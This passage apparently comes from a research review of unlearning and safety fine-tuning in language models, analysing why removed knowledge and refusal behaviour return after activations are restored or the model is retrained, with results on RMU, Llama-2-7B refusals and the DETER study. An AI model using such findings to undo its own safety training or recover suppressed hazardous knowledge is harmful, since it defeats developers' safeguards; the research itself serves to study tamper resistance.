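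RMU edited only three neighbouring blocks and left the rest of the model unchanged. Restoring either of the first two blocks by itself brought the score back to 62% or 63%, and restoring the third raised it to 47%. Putting any single edited block into the original model did almost no harm. The unlearning therefore works only while all three blocks act together. Everything after them is the original network, which gives its old output if it receives its old input, so the knowledge can return without the resistance to change that the word "inertia" suggests.

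SimNPO and ordinary safety fine-tuning change many more layers, so intact layers are a less obvious explanation for why the old behaviour returns after them. But Sharma and Trivedi's tests on refusal do not suggest that later layers pull activations back towards their original state either. They moved the activations step by step from the fine-tuned model's values to the original model's. Refusals stayed at the fine-tuned level until halfway and fell steadily only in the last quarter. If later layers pulled activations back, they should have amplified a small move towards the original values. The curve looks more like a plateau, where the newer behaviour survives partial moves towards the original.

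The old behaviour comes back when the old information is restored, but disturbing the new state with random noise does not bring it back. In Llama-2-7B, noise as large as the difference between the original and modified models left the refusal rate at 98%. Using the original model's activations instead cut the rate to 28%, although 38% of the answers were then unusable.

In this work, inertia means that later layers can still use the original model's activations. Relearning therefore takes little training, since it may need to change only a few early blocks for the rest of the model to work as before. This inertia does not explain why training on unrelated text would change those blocks in the right way. Shared weights and the repair of damage could explain that, and neither depends on a stabilizer. None of these studies tested premise 4 directly by weakening a stabilizer and measuring relearning.

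### Speed of return and knowledge left behind

A model can learn data quickly without any stored knowledge of it, so fast relearning doesn't prove that knowledge survived unlearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs a model that has never seen the data yet reaches full performance after a single training step. It also shows that models containing the same information can recover at different speeds. Larger weight norms can cause such a difference, as with the doubled query and key matrices.

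Leakage measurements call for caution even when a study has a retrained reference. An unlearned model has had extra training that the reference has not, so its weights may differ in length or in other ways that affect how fast it learns anything. Some of the measured leakage could come from a difference in learning speed. Training both models on a new set of invented facts would show whether one of them simply learns faster.

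Slow relearning is equally ambiguous. *DETER* (2026) trained language models with up to a billion parameters from scratch, aiming to keep out medical knowledge. For some models, the researchers only filtered medical documents from the training data, which makes these models much like a retrained reference. For others, they also actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. The suppressed models lost little of their other abilities, but they later learned medicine much more slowly than the filtered models, and more slowly than models that had unlearned it after training. So training can make a model harder to teach than one that merely lacks the knowledge, and in that case the resistance protects the developer's intervention instead of undoing it.
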